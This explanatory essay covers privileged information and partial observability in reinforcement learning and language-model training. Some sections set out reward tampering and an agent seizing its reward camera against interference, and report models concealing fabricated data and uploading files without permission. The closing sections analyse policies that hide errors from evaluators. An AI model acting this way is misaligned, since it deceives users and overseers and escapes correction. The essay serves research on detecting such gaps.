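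The reward-only policy also needed guidance during training. Byrd and colleagues first trained an expert policy that receives ordinary observations, then added a penalty equal to the squared difference between the two policies' actions. If the expert steers by 0.3 and the reward-only policy by 0.1, the penalty is 0.04. This guidance helped a little in Pointmass and Cartpole and much more in Car Racing, where leaving the track ends the episode and the policy receives no more rewards. The 70% result in Car Racing therefore depended considerably on an expert that observed the track.

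### Supplying the reward after training

A policy that relies on its reward still needs that reward after training, and one option is to estimate it. Byrd and colleagues collected 100,000 samples of Cartpole images and trained one network to estimate the reward from them and another to estimate the five-dimensional state. In this test, the reward, a single number, was far easier to estimate than the whole state. The reward-only policy's score fell from 836 to 736 when it used the estimated reward. The state-based policy's score fell from 915 to 189 when it used the estimated state, about the same as random actions (193).

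The other option is to use the reward-only policy as a temporary teacher for a student policy that doesn't need the reward as an input. Byrd and colleagues did this with DAgger, a method in which the student acts, the teacher labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the student learns to copy those actions. In 3D Car Racing, a student that receives only images came close to optimal driving in 70,000 steps, much faster than a policy trained from scratch.

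### The indicator light

Mikulik argued in the alignment essay *Utility ≠ Reward* that a policy can't pursue a reward to which it has no direct access. In a 2019 discussion of the essay, a commenter asked how the policy's goals might change if engineers provided that access. The commenter compared the reward to a small light in the corner of a person's vision that comes on whenever the person does something to increase the number or fitness of their descendants.

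The commenter expected the light to improve people's judgement about which actions are promising, although they would still have to make their own plans for difficult tasks. But the commenter also thought people might come to care about the light itself. This would have evolved more easily than caring directly about genetic fitness, because people had no concept of fitness. If they then discovered that a physical device calculated when to switch the light on, they might tamper with the device.

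Another participant asked how anyone could compute such a signal in time. Whether joining a start-up was a good decision depends on what the person does afterwards, and a reward that arrives at the end of an episode comes too late to guide the policy during that episode. The same participant later suggested joining several episodes together and showing the policy the rewards from the earlier ones, which is essentially what Duan and colleagues call a trial.

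The light is an analogy, and nobody in the exchange offered experimental evidence, but there is a plausible mechanism behind it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context, because widely applicable patterns of thought get reinforced more often. A reward display that looks the same in every task would give a policy an easy way to represent such a goal. It would take experiments to find out how strong this effect is compared with the tendency to learn more specific goals.

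### Delusion boxes and reward tampering

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an extreme version of the danger, in which an agent has a *delusion box* that lets it rewrite its own inputs before it receives them. An ideal agent that maximises the reward it observes would use the box to set that reward to its maximum and would neglect the task. They argued that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would use the box too, while an agent built to gain knowledge would not, because it would learn nothing from inputs it had written itself.

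Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the *observed reward*, which the agent receives, from the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task its designers have in mind. An agent can make the two differ by changing the program that computes the reward or, as with the delusion box, by corrupting the information that the program receives.

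The main example is a grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The intended reward is +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the program that computes the reward starts with the signs reversed. Visiting the user corrects the program. Two special tiles let the agent flip the signs itself.

Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. If the agent visits the user and then does the intended task, it observes a reward of 1. If it avoids the user and delivers only the rocks, it observes 2. An optimal agent that maximises observed reward tampers by flipping the sign for diamonds and delivers everything, which gives an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1.

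Everitt and colleagues analyse several designs that change this incentive. In *current-RF optimisation* ("RF" for reward function), the agent scores possible futures with its current reward function, so it would gain nothing by flipping a sign later. But if it foresees that a correction from the user would change its future behaviour, it has a reason to avoid the user. A variant that plans as though no correction will come neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles.

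In another design, the agent treats feedback from the user as evidence about the intended reward, much as the bandit policy treats a payout as evidence about the arms. The agent has no reason to falsify the feedback, since false feedback would only mislead it. It may still seek more feedback than the user wants to give, and Everitt and colleagues mention the possibility that it would forcefully interrogate the user.

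These results assume, among other things, that the reward function doesn't itself affect the rest of the world. If other people could inspect the function, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The analysis also defines a reinforcement learning agent as any system that optimises a reward signal. It covers what such a system would have reason to do, but not whether training produces one.

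### Would a capable agent take over its reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how its reward is provided. In the paper's example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera reads.

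The agent can test whether its reward depends on what the camera sees by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward is then 1, the evidence favors that hypothesis, and the agent's best plan for maximizing reward is to control the camera and stop anyone from interfering.

The argument assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do and plans rationally under uncertainty, including when it decides whether an experiment is worthwhile. It also assumes that the agent has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis and loses little by running the experiment. Finally, it assumes that some way of taking control exists and that the agent can outmanoeuvre the people who try to stop it.

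The argument's most contestable assumption is that the agent learns what its reward depends on and then plans to get as much reward as possible. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that deep reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating the pizza than eat the pizza without getting the reward. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not include any concern for reward.

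Turner's essay is not a reply to Cohen and colleagues, and a later note limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. For those methods, "will not necessarily" seems easier to defend than "will not", because reward also strengthens a concern for reward if that concern is among the computations that led to the reward.

A reward input weakens this objection to Cohen and colleagues. If a policy has no reward input and has never covered the camera, no update has favoured covering it. The frozen stay-or-switch policy needs no such update, because if one of its arms covered the camera and produced a 1, it would stay with that arm. It doesn't plan, so it would have to find the arm by accident, but a policy that both planned and learned from displayed rewards would be much closer to the agent in Cohen and colleagues' argument. Another common objection, that reward is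 too abstract and too remote from a policy's observations to become its goal, is also much weaker when the reward is one of those observations.

### Altering the displayed reward

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) proposed training a policy that receives its previous reward as part of its observation, then altering the displayed reward at test time and measuring whether the policy's behaviour follows the original reward or the displayed one. The policy should have a memory so that it can keep track of its total reward.

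Hubinger also wanted two comparisons, one with a policy that receives no reward as an input and one with a policy that receives the reward each available action would earn. He suggested adding noise to the displayed reward or replacing it with some function of the reward.

The test is meant to distinguish a goal that training has encoded in the parameters from one that refers to something in the policy's surroundings, but each result also has a less interesting explanation.

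| Behaviour after the change | Hubinger's interpretation | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Earns the original reward but not the displayed one | The goal is in the parameters | Other inputs were sufficient, and the policy ignored the display |
| Earns the displayed reward but not the original one | The goal refers to the display | The policy uses the display as evidence about the task |
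| Earns neither | The goal is in the parameters | The unfamiliar input disrupted the policy |

The bandit shows why the alternative in the middle row should be taken seriously. Suppose the engineer freezes the stay-or-switch policy and inverts the display, so that a payout appears as 0 and a failure as 1. On the second pull, the displayed reward averages 0.82 and the real reward averages 0.18. The policy's behaviour depends entirely on the display, but a rule with two cases fully describes it: stay after a displayed 1 and switch after a displayed 0. Calling the display the policy's goal adds nothing to that description.

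If the good arm were always red and the policy could see colours, training might instead produce a policy that pulls the red arm and ignores the display. The same test would then point to the original reward as the policy's goal. If a policy trained without the reward as an input does equally well in training, the display was redundant, and a policy's failure to follow it is weak evidence about that policy's goals.

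Even a policy that treats the display as its goal could do so for different reasons. Hubinger distinguishes a policy whose objective points to the signal from one that optimizes the signal only to avoid being modified while it pursues something else. Seeing a policy follow the altered display would not show which of the two it is.

Hubinger's proposal contains no results, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run the full comparison. Byrd and colleagues ran experiments with a similar design, but they changed the images and left the reward meaningful. Their policies receive only rewards and past actions as inputs, so altering the reward would certainly change what the policies do. For language models, researchers can run a related test by changing what a model believes about its grader.

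An engineer who needs the input can also make the display and the reward disagree during training. In the bandit, a lamp could come on in episodes where the display is inverted, while the training procedure still updates on the true reward. On the second pull of those episodes, a policy that follows high displayed numbers earns only 0.18, while one that reverses its rule when the lamp is on earns 0.82, so training favours the second policy. This protects against faults that turn the lamp on, but the policy could still follow a false display when the lamp is off.

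## Using simulator state that the policy will not have

A simulator tracks the full state of its simulated world, including the exact position of an object that a robot's camera shows only partly. Engineers can use this state to train a policy that runs on camera images alone. Such information is called *privileged* because it is available to the training procedure but not to the policy when it acts. Engineers can either give the state to the critic or give it to a second policy, the *teacher*, and train the final policy to copy the teacher's actions.

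### A critic that receives the state

Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, gave the state to the critic while training a robot arm to pick up, push and move a block. The method takes its name from the different inputs of the critic and the policy, or "actor". Training ran entirely in simulation:

1. The simulator turns its current state into an image. The policy receives this image and a picture of the goal, and picks an action with some random variation.
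2. The simulator carries out the action and computes the reward, which is positive if the block is close enough to its target and 0 otherwise.
3. The program stores the states and the images side by side, with the action and the reward.
4. The critic learns to predict the total future reward from the stored state, goal and action.
5. The policy picks an action for a stored image. The training procedure uses the critic to calculate which change to that action would raise the predicted reward, and adjusts the policy's parameters in that direction.

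To see how the state affects the policy in the last step, suppose the block is at position 0.8, the action a is a position for the gripper, and the critic predicts −(a − 0.8)². If the policy outputs 0.5, the slope of the prediction is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6, so the update raises the output. The update used the block's position, but the policy received only the image. If a block at 0.2 would produce the same image, updates from that state have a slope of −0.6 and cancel the others. The policy then settles on 0.5, halfway between the two positions.

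Estimating value is much easier for the critic from the state than from an image. In the two-dimensional test tasks, the state consists of four numbers, while a 100 × 100-pixel colour image has 30,000.

Pinto and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm, five times per task, without further training. The table shows the number of successes. "Replay" refers to hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt again with a goal the robot did reach, so failed attempts also produce some reward.

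| Training method | Pick | Push forward | Move block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic receives the state, with replay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Critic receives images, with replay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic receives the state, without replay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Critic receives the state, with replay but no randomised images | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student copies a full-state teacher (DAgger) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in the critic's input, but successes fall from 15 out of 15 to none. Five attempts per task are too few for a precise success rate, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. The next two rows show that, besides the critic's access to the state, the policy needed the replay method and training images with randomly varied textures, lighting and camera positions.

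AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used privileged information about its opponent during training. A player sees enemy units only when their own units are close enough, and AlphaStar's policy had the same restriction. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that the critic received both players' observations to reduce variance. For example, suppose that a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and that a critic without the opponent's view predicts 0.5. A win then gives the player's latest action an advantage of 0.5. If the opponent had already lost most of its army, a critic with the opponent's view might predict 0.9, and the same win would give an advantage of only 0.1, so luck would affect the update less.

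In the test, policies trained with this critic won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for policies whose critic lacked the opponent's information. The policies trained against fixed opponents on one map, with one pairing of the game's three races, so the 60-point difference may not carry over to the full system, which also learned from human games and from a large league of opponents. The full system was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

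### A teacher that knows the state

The second method is called *expert distillation* or *teacher-student training*. Engineers first train a teacher that receives the full state, which makes learning easier. They then run episodes in the simulator and record, at each step, the student's observation and the action the teacher would take in the true state. The student learns to predict the teacher's action from its own observations. With DAgger, this data includes the situations that the student itself gets into.

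The appeal is that the method separates learning to act from learning to see. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, credit it with successes in legged robots and autonomous driving. In the simulated tasks of Pinto and colleagues, the DAgger student learned faster at first than the policy with the privileged critic, even though it later levelled off at a lower score. (The comparison leaves out the time spent training the teacher.)

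Pinto and colleagues suggest that copying might fail when the teacher relies on something the images don't show. That may not be what happened in their own experiments. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) points out that each image gave a virtually complete, unobstructed view of the workspace. If so, the student's trouble probably came more from having to read exact positions from pixels. A much smaller problem isolates the effect of missing information.

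### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

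Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left twice. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the right-hand door is safe is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. The expected reward for opening it is then 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100, or about 6.7. Sounds from opposite sides cancel, so the probability depends only on how many more sounds came from one side than the other.

| Lead of one side over the other | Probability that the other door is safe | Expected reward from opening it |
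|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

With discounted rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best plan is to listen until one side leads by two. This takes about 2.7 sounds per door on average, so the plan earns about 6.7 − 2.7 = 4.0 per door. (If the episode ended at the first door and there were no discounting, it would pay to wait for a lead of three, which earns about 5.2.)

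A teacher that receives the state has the tiger's location as an input, so it opens the safe door at once, never listens, and earns 10 every time. The student makes its first choice before it has any observation of where the tiger is. At this step, the teacher opens the left door in half of the recorded episodes and the right door in the other half, so the student that matches these records most closely opens each door with probability 0.5 and earns −45 on average.

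Neither more recordings nor DAgger helps, because the teacher's labels always say to open a door, never to listen. An engineer could add episodes in which the student must hear two sounds before choosing. The student would then learn to use the sounds to open the door away from the tiger, but it wouldn't learn to listen for them, so in an ordinary episode it would still start by opening a door at random.

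Copying also ignores how much reward a mistake loses. Suppose the student hears two agreeing sounds at the start without a penalty. A student that always picks the teacher's most frequent action averages the full 6.7, but one that reproduces the teacher's frequencies opens the less likely door 3% of the time, so it averages only about 3.6. After only one such sound, even the most frequent action averages −6.5, and the student would do better to keep listening.

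### When copying works

Cai and colleagues prove that the failure can occur even without any opportunity to gather information. They construct a problem with two states, two observations, two actions and a single decision, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. The copied policy falls short of the best available one by at least

(1 − ε)(1 − γ)/4

where ε can be as small as one likes. Here γ is not the discount factor but a measure of how well the observations distinguish the states, with 1 meaning that each observation identifies the state. With γ at 0.5, the shortfall can be almost 0.125. The result holds with unlimited data, whichever policy collects it, and for a whole family of measures of how closely the student matches the teacher.

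They also prove that copying works under the *deterministic filter condition*. The first observation must identify the starting state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state. The student can then work out the state step by step and do what the teacher would do there. The number of episodes and the amount of computation needed for learning grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. If episodes last 100 steps and the student misidentifies any state in at most one episode in a thousand, it loses at most 0.1 on average out of a possible total reward of 100.

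The tiger problem violates this condition at the first step. The problem with two identical rooms also does, but copying the teacher still works there. The teacher always goes through the door. The student has to guess its first move and then learns to alternate, which is the best any policy without the state can do. It loses one move to its initial uncertainty, and no action could have removed that uncertainty sooner. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

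*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares copying with ordinary reinforcement learning in simulated locomotion tasks and in a simplified theoretical model. It treats the choice as a trade-off, because copying needs less computation but has well-documented failures. For a walking robot, the practical question is how much of the hidden state, such as the friction of the floor, the robot can infer from ordinary walking, and how much it could learn only by taking extra actions to find out.

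### Detecting and fixing failed imitation

An engineer can't detect the missing information from the teacher's score, which is a perfect 10 in the tiger problem. The student's training loss is more informative. With the usual logarithmic loss, the student's loss on its first choice can't fall below ln 2, or about 0.69, however large the network or dataset. The loss can also stop falling for other reasons, such as a network that is too small. To check, the engineer can train a second student that also receives the state. If the second student's loss drops to nearly zero, missing information was the cause.

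Two further tests distinguish using information from seeking it. The first counts how often the student takes actions whose only benefit is information, which in the tiger problem is zero. The second gives the student the information without requiring those actions. If the score jumps, as it would for a student that had practised with sounds, the student can use the information but doesn't seek it.

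One remedy is to constrain the privileged teacher so that copying it gives the best policy for the student's inputs. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) credits this approach to Warrington and colleagues (2021). In the tiger problem, such a teacher would have to act the same way in any two situations that sound the same to the student, and the best teacher under that rule would listen.

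Another remedy is to continue training the student on the actual reward. This works only if the student sometimes listens by chance. Because copying has taught it never to listen, the engineer has to add random exploration.

Pinto and colleagues added a loss that trains one layer of the policy to predict the full state, and found that it made training faster and more stable. A tiger-problem student trained this way would learn that when two sounds both indicate the same door, the tiger is behind it with probability 0.97. That would help it decide when to open a door, but the prediction loss doesn't reward it for listening.

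Engineers can also drop the teacher and give the state to a critic, so that training averages the value of each action over the possible states before comparing actions. Suppose the policy currently listens until one side leads by two. For each position of the tiger, a suitable critic values the safe door at 10, the other door at −100 and listening at about 4. Averaged over the two positions, each door is worth −45 and listening is still worth about 4, so the updates favour listening. A teacher instead picks the best action for each position, and the student averages those picks. Listening is never the best action when the position is known, so the teacher never picks it.

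### Why the critic also needs the history

The critic in that example needs the policy's past observations as input. Baisero and Amato show that training with a critic that receives only the state can update the policy in the wrong direction.

Take a policy that nearly always opens a random door at once. On the rare occasions when it listens, it hears one sound and opens the door away from it. Listening therefore earns −1 − 6.5 = −7.5, which is 37.5 better than the usual −45. A critic that receives only the tiger's position learns a value of about −45 for both positions, because almost all of its data comes from random openings. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the critic's value is the same before and after. With no discounting, the training procedure computes

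δ = r + V(s′) − V(s) = −1 − 45 + 45 = −1

and makes listening less likely.

If the critic also receives the history, its value estimate can reflect that the policy has heard a sound. That estimate averages −6.5 after the sound, so δ averages −1 − 6.5 + 45 = 37.5, and the update makes listening more likely.

The error comes from *bootstrapping*, using the critic's prediction in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet. If the training procedure waited for the end of the episode and used the state-only critic only as a baseline, it would compare −7.5 with −45 and get the right answer. PPO and similar methods usually bootstrap, at least partly.

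In general, an unbiased critic's values have to average out to the value of the policy's history h, over all the states s that the history leaves possible. Baisero and Amato prove that a critic of history and state always satisfies this:

V(h) = E[V(h, s)], averaging over s given h

They give a short counterexample for a critic that sees only the state. In the tiger problem, hearing the tiger on the left and then on the right, or the reverse, leaves the probability that it is behind each door at 0.5. If a policy opens a door after one of these histories and keeps listening after the other, the two histories have different values, but averaging V(s) over the possible states gives the same number for both. The value of a state on its own may also not be well defined, because it depends on which histories led there, and histories come in every length. The critic's target can then keep shifting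 with the latest batch of training data.

These objections don't apply when the policy uses only the current observation and that observation identifies the state. This is roughly true of the block tasks of Pinto and colleagues, which may be why their state-only critic did so well.

Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks that require memory or information-gathering, with 20 runs per setting. The state-only critic was competitive on one task. On the others it failed, converged slowly to a poor policy, or in one case learned and then collapsed. The critic given both history and state matched or beat the alternatives on all eight. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent has to visit a priest to find out which branch of a fork leads to heaven, and only the policies trained with this critic learned to do it. At the fork, the state-only critic gave the same value whether or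 not the agent had visited the priest.

Baisero and Amato conjecture that the true state helps because it is a convenient summary, so the critic doesn't have to learn to interpret a long history, and that a state drawn at random from the belief would work just as well. They doubt that the state helps by adding information missing from the history, because the correct update depends only on the value of the history.

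A critic that processes the whole history needs its own memory, which adds computation to training. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) instead gives the critic the state and the contents of the policy's memory. It proves that this also leaves the gradient unbiased, and tests the method on a task in which one agent chases another using vision. In an arena with a wall that blocks the view, the new critic did only marginally better than a state-only critic. The bias that ruined training in Heaven-Hell seems to have mattered little here, so its practical importance depends heavily on the task.

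### What the proofs establish about privileged critics

An unbiased gradient doesn't explain why a privileged critic should learn faster than one with the policy's own inputs. Lambrechts and colleagues offer an explanation based on *aliasing*, which occurs when histories that support different beliefs leave the policy with the same memory.

Suppose a policy in the tiger problem remembers only the latest sound. After "left, left" the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.97, and after "right, left" it is 0.5, but the memory contains "left" in both cases. A critic that receives only this memory must give both situations the same value, and bootstrapping from those values causes an error that more data doesn't remove. A critic that receives both the tiger's position and the latest sound avoids the error, because the position determines how likely each future sound is and the latest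 sound determines what the policy does next.

Lambrechts and colleagues prove upper limits on the error of both critics. For the ordinary critic, the limit has four parts:

error ≤ ε_td + ε_app + ε_shift + ε_alias

The first part comes from the finite amount of training. The second comes from the limited range of functions the critic can represent. The third comes from a mismatch between the steps the algorithm samples and the later steps it bootstraps from. The last part measures the gap between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on memory. This gap is multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the multiplier is 20 when γ is 0.9. The last part is zero for the privileged critic.

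This supports using a privileged critic when the policy has a poor memory, which is common early in training. But the proof compares upper bounds on the errors, and the actual errors may be much smaller. It also assumes linear functions and a fixed rule for updating the memory, while most current systems use neural networks that learn what to remember. A privileged critic can also increase another error, because its advantage estimates vary with the hidden state. The policy's update can depend only on memory, so it can't fit that variation exactly.

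Cai and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about the standard algorithm, even with a critic of history and state. Under common assumptions about which problems are computationally hard, the number of episodes it needs can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Each round of training does only a little computation per episode, so a problem that requires a great deal of computation also requires a great many episodes. Their alternative learns an approximate belief and then computes

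new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × average Q)

where η is a learning rate and the average is over the states that the belief considers possible. This is the averaging of values from the tiger example, carried out explicitly. It needs only a polynomial number of episodes, provided the observations distinguish the states well enough, although the computation can still grow somewhat faster than a polynomial.

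The two results are compatible, since one identifies an error that the state removes and the other concerns the standard method's worst-case performance. Both assume that training has access to the full state. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) briefly surveys this theory and notes that more recent work by Ebi and colleagues covers arbitrary extra information, but that there is still no detailed theory for learned world models that use privileged information.

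### Reference answers, rubrics and hidden tests

When engineers train language models, the privileged information is usually text or code that belongs to the grader:

- A *reference answer* is the known solution to a question, which the grader compares with the model's final answer.
- A *rubric* is a list of criteria, such as "mentions the main side effect", which a second model checks one by one.
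- *Hidden tests* are programs that run the model's code after it has submitted it and check the results.

The policy receives the question and, in most set-ups, none of these. With a pass-or-fail grader, each response yields at most one bit of information about the reference answer, which reaches the policy through the update. In the GRPO example with one correct response out of four, the reference answer affected training only by determining which response got the advantage of 1.73.

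A grader with privileged information doesn't cause the tiger failure, because it scores what the policy did. Suppose a coding task depends on which of two equally likely versions of a library is installed, and the model can run a command to find out. If the hidden tests pass only for code that matches the installed version, a model that guesses passes half the time and one that checks first passes every time. Training on the test results therefore favours checking.

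A teacher that has the reference solution in its prompt can write matching code straight away, so a student that copies it learns to guess the version instead of running the command to find it. Solutions written by people would have the same effect if they left out how the author found the version.

A model can still guess what hidden tests check, and it may have information about its own work that the grader lacks. Both issues are separate from the problem of copying.

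### Teachers that have read the solution

Some recent training methods use a teacher with privileged information. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the same language model often serves as both student and teacher. The student writes a response. The teacher, with the privileged information in its prompt, then computes how likely it would be to write each of the student's tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.7, the update makes that token more likely. The student gets feedback on every token, while a pass-or-fail grader provides one number for the whole response.

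For reasoning problems, *DAPD* (2026) inserts a complete worked solution into the teacher's prompt between two marker lines, while the student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher's instructions are to understand each step, avoid copying or paraphrasing, and derive the same answer through independent reasoning, backtracking where necessary. The last instruction is presumably meant to produce reasoning that a student without the solution could follow.

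This method suits mathematics better than the library example. The problem statement determines the answer, so the student could in principle work out everything in the solution, and there is no equivalent of the tiger's position to discover. However, because the teacher already has an approach that works, it may skip steps that the student may need, such as trying a small case first or checking an intermediate result.

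*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) measures how much the reference solution contributes by also training students whose teacher had no reference solution. In experiments with Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, these students still showed much of the improvement over the original model. Students even improved when the teacher's prompt contained the answer to a different problem.

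When the models could reason at length before answering, students whose teacher had the correct answer or a full worked solution scored about 0.6 points higher after 100 training steps than the student whose teacher had neither. The uncertainty intervals for both differences included zero. When the models had to answer directly, students whose teacher had the full solution scored lowest, 5.32 points below those whose teacher had only the answer and 10.81 points below the student whose teacher had neither.

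Those last differences came with changes in response length, so they don't show that the student learned worse mathematics from the full solution. Even so, a comparison with the original model is not enough. From that alone, a reader would credit the reference solution with gains the student made without one and miss a case where the solution made the student worse.

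## Finding what the policy sees and the grader does not

Sometimes the grader has less information than the policy. A coding assistant may read dozens of web pages and run commands for an hour, while the person who scores it sees only a one-page summary. The training procedure then computes the reward from a partial record of the episode. Two episodes that leave the same record get the same reward, even if one went badly wrong.

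### Comparing the two sets of inputs

An engineer can look for such gaps by listing everything the policy received and everything it changed, then comparing that list with the exact input the grader received.

| Where to look | What the policy may observe or do | What the grader may receive | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera views | Feel through joint sensors whether it grips an object | Video from one angle | Film the same episode from a second angle |
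| Tool outputs | Read whole web pages and error messages | The final answer or a shortened log | Replay the episode with the full outputs on display |
| Files | Write notes, change settings, upload data | Only the files submitted for grading | Compare the whole disk, and the network log, before and after |
| Intermediate reasoning | Write out a plan, including any shortcuts | The final answer | Score the answer again with the reasoning attached |
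| Later consequences | Leave code that fails next week | The state when scoring ends | Run the result again after a delay |

Users of ChatGPT's web-browsing feature didn't see the online content that the model had read, but they could still rate its answers, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on those ratings.

Files can hide more serious misbehavior. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and conceal this from the user. Another model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. The upload worked, but the citation didn't. If the citation had worked, a grader that only checked whether it led to a real page would have found nothing wrong. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly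 disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that these individual cases are not evidence of how often such misbehavior occurs.

A direct test for a gap is to build two episodes that differ in one important respect, such as whether a file was deleted, and give both records to the grader. If the scores are the same, the grader either didn't receive the information that differed or didn't use it. A person grading a log of several thousand lines, for example, may read only the last page. Moving the line that shows the difference to the last page and scoring the episode again shows which problem it is.

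### Human feedback on a partial record

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out how these gaps affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of episodes, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

In their model, an episode is a sequence of states s with a true return G(s), the total reward a fully informed person would assign. The evaluator receives only the observations O(s), and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about which sequence s′ produced them. The evaluator therefore values the episode at

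G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

This is an average over everything that might have happened, given the record. The evaluator prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with probability

σ(β · (G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the better-looking episode. With β at 1, an apparent advantage of 2 wins 88% of comparisons.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had observed everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs up to a constant. It then trains the policy to maximise how good its episodes look. The same conclusion applies to direct preference optimization, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

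They predict two failures, which they define by comparison with a truly optimal policy:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the evaluator overestimates the policy's returns by more on average, and the policy's apparent return is higher.
- *Overjustification* means that the evaluator underestimates the policy's returns by less on average, but the policy's true return is lower. The policy pays to make a good impression.

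If the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these failures. The theorem assumes that the evaluator's choices follow the formula above. Lang and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but they consider it optimistic because the problems with real evaluators could be at least as bad.

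### Two outcomes with the same log

In the main example, an agent's task is to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that discards error messages. If the agent stops, or if the installation fails with its error messages discarded, the log mentions only the drivers.

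Suppose that a hidden failure is worth 1 less to the evaluator than a disclosed one. The evaluator's *suspicion* is the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the drivers. At 50% suspicion, they value such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| Outcome | True return | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
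| CUDA fails, error hidden | −5 | −2 | −4.4 |
| CUDA fails, error in the log | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 | 11 |

If the installation works half the time, the three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return, 50% suspicion | Apparent return, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | **3.5** |
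| Install and discard errors | 3 | **4.5** | 3.3 |

When the evaluator's suspicion of a failure is 50%, training prefers the policy that hides its errors, although normal logging is actually better. This is deceptive inflation, by an average of 1.5. Training prefers normal logging only when suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. For a hiding penalty of r, the threshold is 5/(5 + r). If the penalty is zero, training prefers hiding whenever the evaluator has any doubt that a failure occurred.

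Making evaluators more suspicious can cause the opposite failure, overjustification. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers. Stopping has a true return of 1, compared with −2.5 for an attempt with normal logging. But at 90% suspicion, stopping looks like a cover-up, and its apparent return is −4.4. The apparent return is still −2.5 for the attempt with normal logging and about −2.9 for one that discards errors. Training therefore favours the attempt with normal logging, even though it will probably fail, because evaluators can see from the log that the agent hid nothing.

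The agent chooses its command before the installation succeeds or fails, so it doesn't need any information that the evaluator lacks. A policy that never found out whether its installations worked would get the same rewards and could learn the same behaviour. The agent also doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. Lang and colleagues call the behaviour deceptive, but they use a definition based on systematically producing false beliefs, which doesn't require the policy to represent what the evaluator believes.

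The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly. An evaluator who knew that the policy always discards errors would treat a log showing only the drivers as a certain failure, so normal logging would earn more reward. In practice, training keeps changing the policy, and the evaluator's beliefs lag behind. If hidden failures become rare and evaluators grow less suspicious, hiding errors starts to increase reward again.

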